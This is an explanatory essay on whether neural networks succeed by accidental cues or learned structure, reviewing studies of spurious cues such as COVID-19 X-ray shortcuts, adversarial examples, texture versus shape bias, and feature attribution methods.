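# Does deep learning succeed by luck? Accidental features, learned structure and the opacity of neural networks

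## What does it mean to say that deep learning works by luck?

Deep learning gets a computer to do a task by giving it examples instead of rules. It uses an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network's outputs are right. Such networks label photographs, translate between languages and steer cars. Nobody wrote down a method for them to follow, and researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain one. Some think a trained network has picked up many features that happen to correlate with the right answers, so its success is in some sense luck. Others think training finds real structure in the task and organises the network to use it.

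An early case, described in Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, first published in October 2016), shows why the first view is tempting. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. A computer recorded the road through a camera, along with what Pomerleau did at the wheel. After a few minutes he would let it steer by itself, and it steered well until one day the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel in time. Back in the lab, he could not find the fault by reading the program, and he worked out what had happened only after testing the network on many different images. It had been using the grass along the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

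(A more famous story has a network learning to spot tanks and turning out to have learned something irrelevant about the photographs. It is probably not true. The essayist Gwern collected versions going back to 1992, found that they contradict one another, and traced the likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.)

Whether Pomerleau's network was lucky on all the roads before the bridge depends on what we mean by "lucky", and we need some terms to explain that.

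### How a network comes by its answers

MIT's *Explained neural networks* describes a network as thousands or even millions of simple processing nodes, densely interconnected and usually arranged in layers. Each node multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the *weight* of the connection it arrived on. It then adds up the results and a constant of its own, and passes the total through a simple rule, often one that just replaces negative totals with zero. The first layer receives raw data such as pixels, and the last gives the answer. If two networks have the same wiring and the same rule, only their weights and constants can explain why one recognises dogs and the other recognises nothing.

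Training sets the weights. It needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and it uses *gradient descent*, which works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have a single weight, $w = 1$, that multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is −16. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step changes the weight to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and lowers the squared error to 0.64. A second step raises the output to 5.84. A real network adjusts all its weights at once, and does so many times, on many examples.

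In the recipe as taught at Brown University (2020), the programmer starts every weight at a random value and randomly shuffles the training examples before each pass through them. A number called the *random seed* fixes these choices. Changing the seed produces a different network, even with the same data and task. The programmer also regularly checks the network on *held-out data*, which are examples kept back from training. A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so only the held-out score is evidence of whether it has learned the task.

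A *feature* is a property of the input that a network's internal activity responds to, whether or not people have a word for it. Roadside grass could be a feature, and so could a statistical pattern in fur that nobody has named. A *representation* is the whole pattern of internal activity, a list of numbers, that a network produces for a given input. Researchers have three main ways of investigating features and representations. *Feature attribution* scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the internal activity. In an *intervention*, researchers change the internal activity and observe how the output changes.

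### The luck argument in its own texts

The argument that deep learning works by luck has no standard statement, but a good place to begin is *Bigger than a Blackbox*, an essay by Robin K. Hill on the *Communications of the ACM* site. Hill consulted its latest reference on 28 July 2023, so the essay dates from that summer or soon after. Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, was answering Matt Welsh, who had written in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill asks what it would mean to understand them. The essay's example is an image classifier that recognises dogs very well, but whose nodes don't obviously correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur. Hill sees no reason to expect that they would. The reasoning has five steps.

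1. Words would make excellent explanations, but no words are going to turn up in the network. Even if the training data contained the labels "nose" and "ears", a node that went with one of those labels would be tied to a string of text and nothing more.
2. A node might get its meaning from its position among the other nodes. Perhaps so, but anyone who has the program already has all the connections, and is none the wiser.
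3. People assume that they recognise dogs by the features they list. They may really be going by the gait, or the tilt of the head, or the nap of the fur. The checklist against which everyone compares the nodes is itself doubtful.
4. Suppose that some network of nodes and connections does represent reality. The artificial one developed under the constraints of its own architecture, and there is no reason for its nodes to fall in the same places.
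5. Why should a non-human system pick out human features at all? Western societies once sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and anyone would be astonished to find those four as nodes in a network.

Hill concludes that the search for meaningful feature nodes is misguided. On this view, the network is a "white box" because every number in it is visible, and it seems mysterious because we try to force those numbers into familiar concepts.

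This is a persuasive argument against expecting a wet-nose node, but it supports luck, a word Hill never uses, only if we add the premise that a feature foreign to human thinking can track dogs only by accident. Hill's own aside about DNA counts against that premise, because DNA settles whether an animal is a dog better than its nose does, yet nobody perceives DNA. Hill also discusses word2vec, a system that turns words into lists of numbers, in which "king", "male" and "female" combine arithmetically into something close to "queen". Hill plays this down on the grounds that people made the input, so of course the structure they put in comes out again. But Hill thereby concedes that training preserved the structure and that simple arithmetic is enough to find it. Steps 4 and 5 are rhetorical questions, but we can test whether separately trained networks put similar features in similar places.

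David Chapman, who has a PhD in artificial intelligence, is much harsher in *Better without AI* and its technical companion, "Gradient Dissent". The companion's opening chapter is titled "Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful", and its summary in the 2024 audiobook, part of Matt Arnold's podcast *Fluidity*, calls neural networks poorly understood, data hungry and "unfixably unreliable". In a later chapter Chapman writes that the people who build current AI try out variations on mechanisms with no theory to guide them, which would make the designs lucky finds, whatever happens inside them. But in a chapter on image classifiers, Chapman takes them as proof that one can understand such networks as running algorithms. The algorithm described there checks in parallel for a vast number of "simple, shallow patterns", and in Chapman's view the shallowness of those patterns makes the system untrustworthy.

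The best source for the claim that there is no mechanism to find is *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, by the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram. He simplifies learning systems until every step fits in a picture. He starts with an ordinary network of about 100 parameters that learns a simple function with a few jumps in it. Retraining it gives a different network each time. He then thins out the connections and finally removes continuous weights.

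One of these bare systems is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once according to a fixed table of rules. Each cell has one of three colours, and the table has 27 entries. Wolfram wants a pattern that starts from a single coloured cell, survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. He begins with a blank table, changes one entry at random, discards the change if it takes the lifetime further from 40, and repeats. This procedure reaches the target, and different sequences of random changes produce different tables. The tables seem to meet the target in quite different ways, none of which looks like anything an engineer would have designed.

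In a second system, the "rule array", each cell can follow either of two rules at each step, so the choice of rules is a crude stand-in for a network's weights. When the target is survival for exactly 50 steps, Wolfram can build a simple solution by hand, by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right spot. Random mutation usually finds a much more tangled solution instead. Rule arrays can also learn the original function, and one came close to computing it after 50,000 mutations. When Wolfram ran all possible starting states through such an array, including kinds it had never trained on, the most common outcome was a blank row, but the next most common outcomes were correct values of the function. These systems therefore generalise to some extent, without any mechanism that Wolfram can identify.

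Wolfram concludes that training finds some wild computation that "just happens to achieve the right results". He ties this to computational irreducibility, his term for when the outcome of a process can't be found faster than by running it step by step. Shorter descriptions may work in some places, but he thinks a general explanation of how a trained system does what it does can't be given.

This is the most direct case for luck, and the pictures support it for the systems they show. It is much less clear how far it applies to ordinary networks. Random mutation is a blind search, while gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight. Critics of AI sometimes blur this difference. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a trained AI as a mostly working answer that a simple optimizer "stumbled over" by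 trial and error. The difference in targets matters even more. "Survive for exactly 40 steps" has no sub-problem whose solution would help with the rest, and nothing learned from one case applies to another, so it is hard to see what an organised solution would gain over a tangled one. By contrast, an edge detector that helps a network recognise dogs also helps with cats and buses. Wolfram does report that his conventionally trained networks were hard to read, but that doesn't show there was nothing in them to read, and only the mutated systems come with a simple hand-made solution for comparison.

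So the three critics make different complaints. Hill thinks the features are probably not human ones and that people should stop looking for human ones. Chapman thinks the features are shallow and the systems unreliable, but that the systems can be understood. Wolfram's systems reach their targets well enough, but he denies that there is, in general, an explanation of how they do so.

### Three claims in one word

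"Luck" covers at least three claims here, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

*The cues are accidental.* The network relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but isn't part of what makes the answer right. Grass, for example, may predict that a road goes left, but it doesn't cause the road to go left. Janelle Shane described this kind of luck in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), when she wrote that image taggers that find sheep in empty green fields rely on "probability and luck".

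*The outcome of the training run is accidental.* With another random seed, the same data would have produced a network that works differently, and perhaps less well.

*The inside is disorganised.* The network produces the right outputs, but nothing within it corresponds to a method.

Pomerleau's network fits the claim about cues and probably neither of the others. The grass was in the data, so a network that started from different weights would most likely have relied on it too, and steering along the edge of a green region is an orderly procedure. Wolfram's automata fit the other two claims but not the one about cues. They have no misleading data to learn from, because the target is exact and the tables match it, yet the result depends on the sequence of mutations and shows no visible design. Castelvecchi's article describes a third combination. In 2014 the computer scientist Jeff Clune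 and his team found images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that networks confidently classify as objects, such as black-and-yellow stripes classified as a school bus. Stripes are a poor reason to call something a bus, but networks trained on different data sets responded to the same patterns in the same way, which would be unexpected if each network's peculiarities were an accident of its own training.

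Each claim also needs a different kind of experiment. Researchers can test whether a cue is accidental by changing the data, and whether a training run succeeded by accident by changing the random seed. Disorder inside the network is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to examine the internal activity and have some idea of what order would look like. A high score on held-out data, the standard evidence that a network works, does not settle any of the three claims. It does rule out a fourth idea that people sometimes confuse with them, that the features match the labels by sheer coincidence.

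### What coincidence can and cannot explain

Take 20 photographs, each with the label "dog" or "not dog", and a million features that have nothing to do with dogs. Each feature says yes or no to each photograph at random, like a coin toss. The chance that a given feature agrees with all 20 labels is one in $2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576, so the number of perfect matches to expect is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^{20}} \approx 0.95$$

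The chance that at least one of the million gets a perfect score is about 61 per cent, so anybody who searched them all and kept the best could easily end up with a dog detector that has a perfect score but can't detect dogs.

Now label ten more photographs. The expected number of features that agree with all 30 labels is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^{30}} \approx 0.0009$$

and a feature that got through the first 20 by chance has one chance in 1,024 of getting through the next ten.

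Training a real network selects from far more than a million possibilities, and a large enough pool will always contain one that fits the training examples by coincidence. The size of the pool makes no difference on held-out data, because the network has already been chosen. A network that is only guessing has a one in 1,024 chance of getting ten held-out labels right, whether training picked it from a million candidates or a trillion. On 1,000 held-out photographs, half of them of dogs, guessing by coin toss gets about 500 right, give or take about 16. A score of 900 is about 25 standard deviations higher. The one real exception is when developers keep going back to the same held-out set and keep whichever network does best on it, which makes that set part of the search.

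All this assumes that the feature and the fresh labels have no connection. A spurious cue differs from a coincidence because it does have one. Suppose the photographer took every dog picture in a park and every other picture indoors. Then "green along the bottom" would match the label in all 20 pictures, in all 30, or in 3,000. Holding back some of the photographs does not expose the cue, because they come from the same photographer. The cue does not have to be perfect, either. One that agrees with the label 95 times in 100 has about a 21 per cent chance of matching all 30, more than 200 million times the chance of a random feature.

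Held-out accuracy can rule out luck in the sense of coincidence, but not the possibility that the network depends on some circumstance of how people gathered the data. Checking for that requires testing on data from somewhere else. Researchers call such a change in the data *distribution shift*, and the bridge in Pomerleau's case was an example.

### The opposing claim, and what would support it

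Most of the field would say that training does find structure. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is about how networks learn the "rich internal representations" that hard tasks require. *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, says it was already the prevailing wisdom that networks discover new representations of the data, whereas older methods relied on features coded by hand. The article also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling a deep network "an opaque mess of connections and weights". Many people believe both that training finds structure and that the resulting network is opaque.

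Theory doesn't settle the question either. Enough simple units can in principle carry out any algorithm, as the blogger kripken (2026) points out. That includes both tidy algorithms and hopelessly tangled ones, so the answer depends on which kind training produces, and researchers are still working out which algorithms trained networks run.

We can give *structure* a testable definition as internal organisation that recurs across training runs, that the network uses to produce its output, and that still works on new kinds of input. A feature can meet this definition even if people have no name for it and have never thought of it, so Hill's objection does not apply.

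Researchers can test whether a network's organisation recurs by training several networks from different seeds and comparing their representations. The same organisation should recur if it comes from the task, but not if Wolfram's automata are a fair model of real networks.

A probe may be able to read "there is grass on the left" from a network's activity even if nothing later in the network depends on that information. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity and see how the output responds. Suppose someone had been able to alter the part of the activity in Pomerleau's network that represented grass, and the steering had then changed by the amount expected from that change. That would have been good evidence that the network steered by the grass, and therefore that it was using a structure that represented a bad cue.

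For new kinds of input, one needs cases where the suspected cue and the right answer come apart: roads without verges, or sheep indoors.

Researchers can also check their methods by running the same probe or comparison on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. If the apparent structure turns up there too, it came from the architecture, the input or the method itself, not from training.

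## Do networks decide by cues that only happen to go with the right answer?

The story of Pomerleau's roadside grass is a single anecdote from 1991. Researchers have since run controlled tests for spurious cues, most thoroughly on image classifiers, and have found many. They disagree about whether every cue that looks senseless to people is spurious.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that this accuracy came from how the data had been collected. The groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the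 films, would match the diagnosis perfectly. A network could therefore score well by telling the sources apart, without detecting the disease.

To see whether networks fall into it, DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset in the same way. It had 408 positive X-rays from a public collection that draws on journal articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They trained a standard image network on most of these X-rays and tested it on some they had held back and on others from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They also trained a network on the Spanish X-rays and tested it on the first dataset.

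DeGrave and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen positive X-ray a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out images from their own dataset, the networks scored above 0.99 in both directions. On the other dataset they scored 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. (A news article from the Allen School (2021) says that accuracy fell by half, which would be a good deal worse.)

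DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer accidental differences between the positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data, because both sets came from the same region and the same research team had published them. Yet the networks did just as badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

A drop like this doesn't prove that a network used spurious cues, so the researchers tested other explanations. One was that the network was too complex, but simpler models showed the same gap. Another was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

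The most direct evidence came from editing the images. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the left or right side of the body. Saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution, had highlighted these letters, so DeGrave and colleagues tested their effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In their published example, the network's output at first gave odds of about one in a million that the negative patient had COVID-19. Pasting in the letter from the positive X-ray raised the odds to about even. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the output more. In another example, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, raised the odds more than 600-fold.

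The letter was not the network's only cue. After the positive X-ray received the other letter, the network still favoured a positive result by about 79 to 1, down from about 22,000 to 1. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, it changed the letters, the image borders and the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs. About half of it disappeared in new hospitals, and some of the rest may also have come from shortcuts, because networks can recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray there too. They did not measure that share, so "a minority" is an inference. It implies that a network can pass a test on outside data while using the wrong cue.

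COVID-Net, one of the models that prompted the study, reached several hospitals, but DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

### Confident without the object

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that ordinary classifiers also give confident answers from small subsets of an image's pixels in which people can make out almost nothing, whereas a letter on an X-ray is visible to anyone who looks for it. Their method starts with a full image and repeatedly masks the pixels that matter least to the network's confidence, until it reaches a minimal set that still keeps confidence above a chosen level.

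Much of this work used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes. One type of network classified 95.2 per cent of the full test images correctly, and 94.8 per cent when it received only 5 per cent of each image, or about 51 pixels. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced images. Four people who tried to classify images reduced in this way averaged 19.2 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

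On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of full-sized photographs, a network needed on average 9.14 per cent of an image's pixels to be at least 90 per cent confident. Many of those pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

The network does not necessarily rely on those pixels when it has the whole photograph. A set of pixels can be enough to produce an answer without being what normally produces it, and one image can have several such sets. Two versions of the search picked out different parts of the CIFAR-10 images, and a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge came from how the procedure broke ties.

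Networks might also just be overconfident when they receive strange input. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks from scratch on the 5 per cent scraps. These networks scored almost as well on scraps of test images as ordinary networks do on full ones, while networks trained on random scraps got only about half right. They conclude that the scraps contain real statistical patterns in the benchmark. That is probably true in part, but the original network's responses to the whole test image determined which of its pixels to keep, so the selection itself could reveal the answer, much as the words someone underlines in a book reveal what they think it is about.

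The scraps are also surprisingly specific to one network. A second network with the same architecture but different starting weights classified only 25.8 per cent of the first one's scraps correctly. So the benchmark seems to contain many patterns that work, and the random seed has some influence on which ones a network uses.

Networks needed fewer pixels to reach their wrong answers than their right ones, which suggests that relying on so few pixels contributes to mistakes. Deleting random pixels during training and testing lowered one network's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on normal images but raised it by 6 points on blurred or otherwise damaged ones. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter nevertheless calls overinterpretation a dataset problem, and the article suggests photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds.

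### Why training would settle for a substitute

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, argue that we should expect current training methods to produce networks that use cues like the sky, even when there is a traffic light in the picture. They imagine a woman in a foreign country learning the local word for "fire truck" from pictures. Every picture of a fire truck happens to have a small blue line in it, and no other picture does. She could decide that the word means "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line", and she would be right about every picture she has seen.

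Their definition makes this precise. Let $f$ be the correct labelling of all possible images and $T$ the training set. A *false structure* is a different rule $g$ such that

$$g(x) = f(x) \ \text{for every } x \in T, \qquad g(x) \neq f(x) \ \text{for some } x \notin T$$

Training only compares answers on $T$, so it cannot distinguish $g$ from $f$. Thesing and colleagues conjecture that deep learning ends up with a false structure that correlates well with the true one, so the network succeeds. They also conjecture that this false structure is simpler than the true one, so the network learns it first and from less data, but unstable, so tiny changes to the input can make it fail.

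One of their experiments shows how large the difference in simplicity can be. A small network received two numbers. The first determined the right answer, which switched between 0 and 1 at six thresholds. The second gave the answer away, because it was 0.0001 when the answer was 1 and 0 otherwise. The network learned to use this giveaway from seven examples and still used it after training on 5,000. Without the giveaway, 5,000 examples were too few for the network to learn the real rule, but 10,000 were enough.

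In another experiment, a network has to say whether a light stripe on a dark background is horizontal or vertical. The images have 32 × 32 pixels and the stripe is 3 pixels wide, so it covers 96 pixels and leaves 928 dark ones. Normally light would be 1 and dark would be 0. Thesing and colleagues subtracted a small amount $a$ from every pixel in the horizontal images and added it to every pixel in the vertical ones, which people can't see. The pixel totals are then

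$$\text{horizontal: } 96 - 1024a, \qquad \text{vertical: } 96 + 1024a$$

With $a = 0.01$ these come to 85.76 and 106.24, so a network can get every answer right by adding up the brightness and ignoring the stripe. After training on 60 such images, the network scored 100 per cent on new images made the same way. When the researchers reversed the shifts, so that the horizontal images were brighter, it scored 0 per cent.

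Even here it was hard to say exactly what the network had learned. If it had simply compared the total with 96, it would have kept scoring 100 and 0 per cent for smaller values of $a$, but with $a$ between 0.006 and 0.007 it scored 98.5 and 0.6 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence that a network will use an easy cue when one is available. They are weaker evidence about photographs, because the researchers planted the cue. The definition is also very broad, since a rule that fits the training data counts as false if it is wrong about even one other image. For real images, Thesing and colleagues rely mainly on *adversarial examples*, which are images altered in a way people can hardly see to make the network give the wrong answer.

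Such weaknesses are easy to find. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that they could change a normally trained network's answer by altering an image in any of about 50 mutually perpendicular directions, before the alteration became noticeable. But that a network is easy to fool doesn't show that whatever the attacker exploits only happens to go with the right answer.

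### Training on images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment which suggests that "false" is the wrong word for at least some of these patterns.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class for it, say "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the classifier answers "cat". This uses gradient descent, but on the pixels instead of the weights. To a person the picture still shows a dog.
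4. Label the altered picture "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set. Nearly every label now looks wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes in two ways. In one version they picked them at random, so that what people see in a picture says nothing about its label. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". The results on ordinary test images were:

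| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more striking result even though the scores are lower. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call an ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. Only the tiny alterations in the training pictures could have taught the new network to label ordinary photographs correctly. Since it could use what it had learned from those alterations to recognise real cats, ordinary photographs of cats must contain something similar. Features that people can't see therefore do generalise to new photographs, and are not just noise in one training set or a quirk of the first classifier.

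Ilyas and colleagues describe this with two definitions. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ assign a number to each image $x$. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$ of small changes:

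$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards the first property regardless of the second. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

A little of the visible information can leak into the randomly labelled version, but this explains only a small part of the score, and under the fixed rule it would lower the score. Not all adversarial examples work this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment successfully but separated such examples from what they call adversarial bugs, which are flaws specific to one set of weights. They told the two apart by checking whether an altered image also changed the answers of four networks trained from other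 random seeds.

The two kinds respond differently to random cropping, rotation and similar changes. After these changes, 95.1 per cent of images from a standard attack kept their wrong label, compared with 3.9 per cent of the images that Crawford and colleagues had designed not to affect other networks. Most of the latter (85.7 per cent) returned to the correct label. Weak attacks mostly exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited features that the networks shared.

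A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has not replicated as well. They built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a network that resisted attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, accuracy under a fairly strong attack was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained specifically to resist attacks. So removing fragile features from the data doesn't seem to be enough to make a network resist attacks.

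### Real features or artefacts?

Even if the invisible patterns help to predict labels, the network may not have discovered something about cats. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) thinks that the debate has been limited to a choice between signal and noise, and adds a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It is useful for prediction because it indicates where the light is, but most of its appearance comes from the lens, and nobody in the scene would have seen it.

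The features may instead be real, and people badly equipped to notice them. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, and may see striking patterns in a bird's plumage where people see only a dull, dark surface. If we called everything we couldn't perceive an artefact, we would have to call those patterns artefacts too.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let "grue" mean green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so why do we expect emeralds to be green after that date rather than blue? W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that has proved useful. This shows only that our categories have worked for us, and doesn't rule out others that would work as well or better. A network without our evolutionary history might find some of them.

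Buckner suggests telling the difference by learning which features come from which design choices, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and checking whether acting on the feature has the expected effects in the world. The second check can go wrong if the methods are too similar. Networks that differ only in their random seed could all produce the same artifact, just as cameras with the same lens could all produce the same flare.

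Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a better version of that check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built one training set from the robust features of a classifier trained to resist attacks, and another from the non-robust features of a normally trained classifier. They trained networks on each set by methods that don't rely on labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing added noise, and then trained a simple classifier on each network's representations. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that full images gave, whichever method they used. Non-robust features gave as little as 31 per cent, and as little as 13 per cent on a harder set of images. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that mainly suit training with labels.

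This does make the lens-flare interpretation more plausible, but I wouldn't call it settled.

A faint pattern that happens to separate cats from dogs does little to help a network fill in missing patches, so a network trained on that task probably won't learn it, even if the pattern is real. But Ilyas and colleagues still showed that a network trained only on such patterns could classify ordinary photographs it had never seen. Buckner thinks that whether a feature counts as an artefact depends partly on what it is for, since a director who wants lens flares in a film does not regard them as artefacts.

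People may also be able to detect these patterns to some extent. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people images that look like nonsense and asked which label a computer would give each one. For most of the images, people chose the computer's label more often than they would have by chance.

### Texture or local shape?

Most of the networks in these experiments were designed before 2018, and none is a large language model. A dispute about texture gives some idea of how far the findings apply to newer image models.

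In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified these images by shape, while the networks mostly classified them by texture. The finding became very influential and fitted the idea that networks pick up surface patterns and miss the object.

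In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to the experiment's design. The "texture" often included colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more weight. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice also shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, and this can differ from the cue it needs in a normal picture.

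So they removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. A conventional network, ResNet50, kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without the overall outline, but only 28 per cent when the parts were broken up too. Twenty people who did the same task kept 76 per cent in that last condition.

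Judging by these figures, the older network depended mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. The two studies are closer than their titles suggest, because in both the network did not need the overall outline. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, so some of the drop may come from how strange the images look. Neither texture nor local shape is obviously a spurious cue. Fur, for example, is part of what a cat looks like, unlike the lettering on an X-ray, which has nothing to do with the lungs.

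Newer training can make networks depend much less on local shape. The same ResNet50 design, trained with a modern recipe, kept 62 per cent of its accuracy when the parts were broken up, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65 per cent. Models trained on images together with text came closest to people. Some other designs, including EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

Burgert and colleagues also found that the cues networks rely on vary with the subject matter. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images put more weight on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. This pattern makes sense if networks use whatever predicts the labels in their training images, but a built-in preference for texture would not produce it.

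## Can feature attribution show which cues a network uses?

DeGrave and colleagues knew which letters to swap on their X-rays because saliency maps had highlighted them. Such maps can help find spurious cues because they are meant to mark the parts of a picture that mattered to the output. But "mattered" can mean several things, and some maps that look convincing have little to do with anything the network learned.

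### How the scores are calculated

The simplest method uses the gradient. Training calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the same calculation can show how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A saliency map shows these values as an image.

However, a slope describes only the effect of very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so an attribution based on the gradient is also zero, even though changing the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

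Their own method, *integrated gradients*, needs a baseline $x'$, which is an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and averages the slopes along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

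*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, so practical methods approximate the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best known of these methods, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three reasonable conditions. One is that a feature's score must not fall when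 the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, and both inputs are 1. The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ and averages 1/2 along the line. So $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1/2, and by symmetry so does $x_2$.

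If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, $x_1$ has the same value in the baseline and the real input, so $x_1 - x'_1 = 0$ and its attribution is zero. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is 1 along the whole path, so all the attribution goes to $x_2$.

Both calculations are correct. If $x_1$ is oxygen and $x_2$ is a spark, they contribute equally to a fire when the baseline is a place that has neither. When the baseline is an ordinary room, which always has oxygen, the fire is due entirely to the spark. A score therefore always depends on a baseline that somebody chose, and a heatmap doesn't show which one. For images, the usual baseline is all black, so integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even if the network recognises black cats by their black fur.

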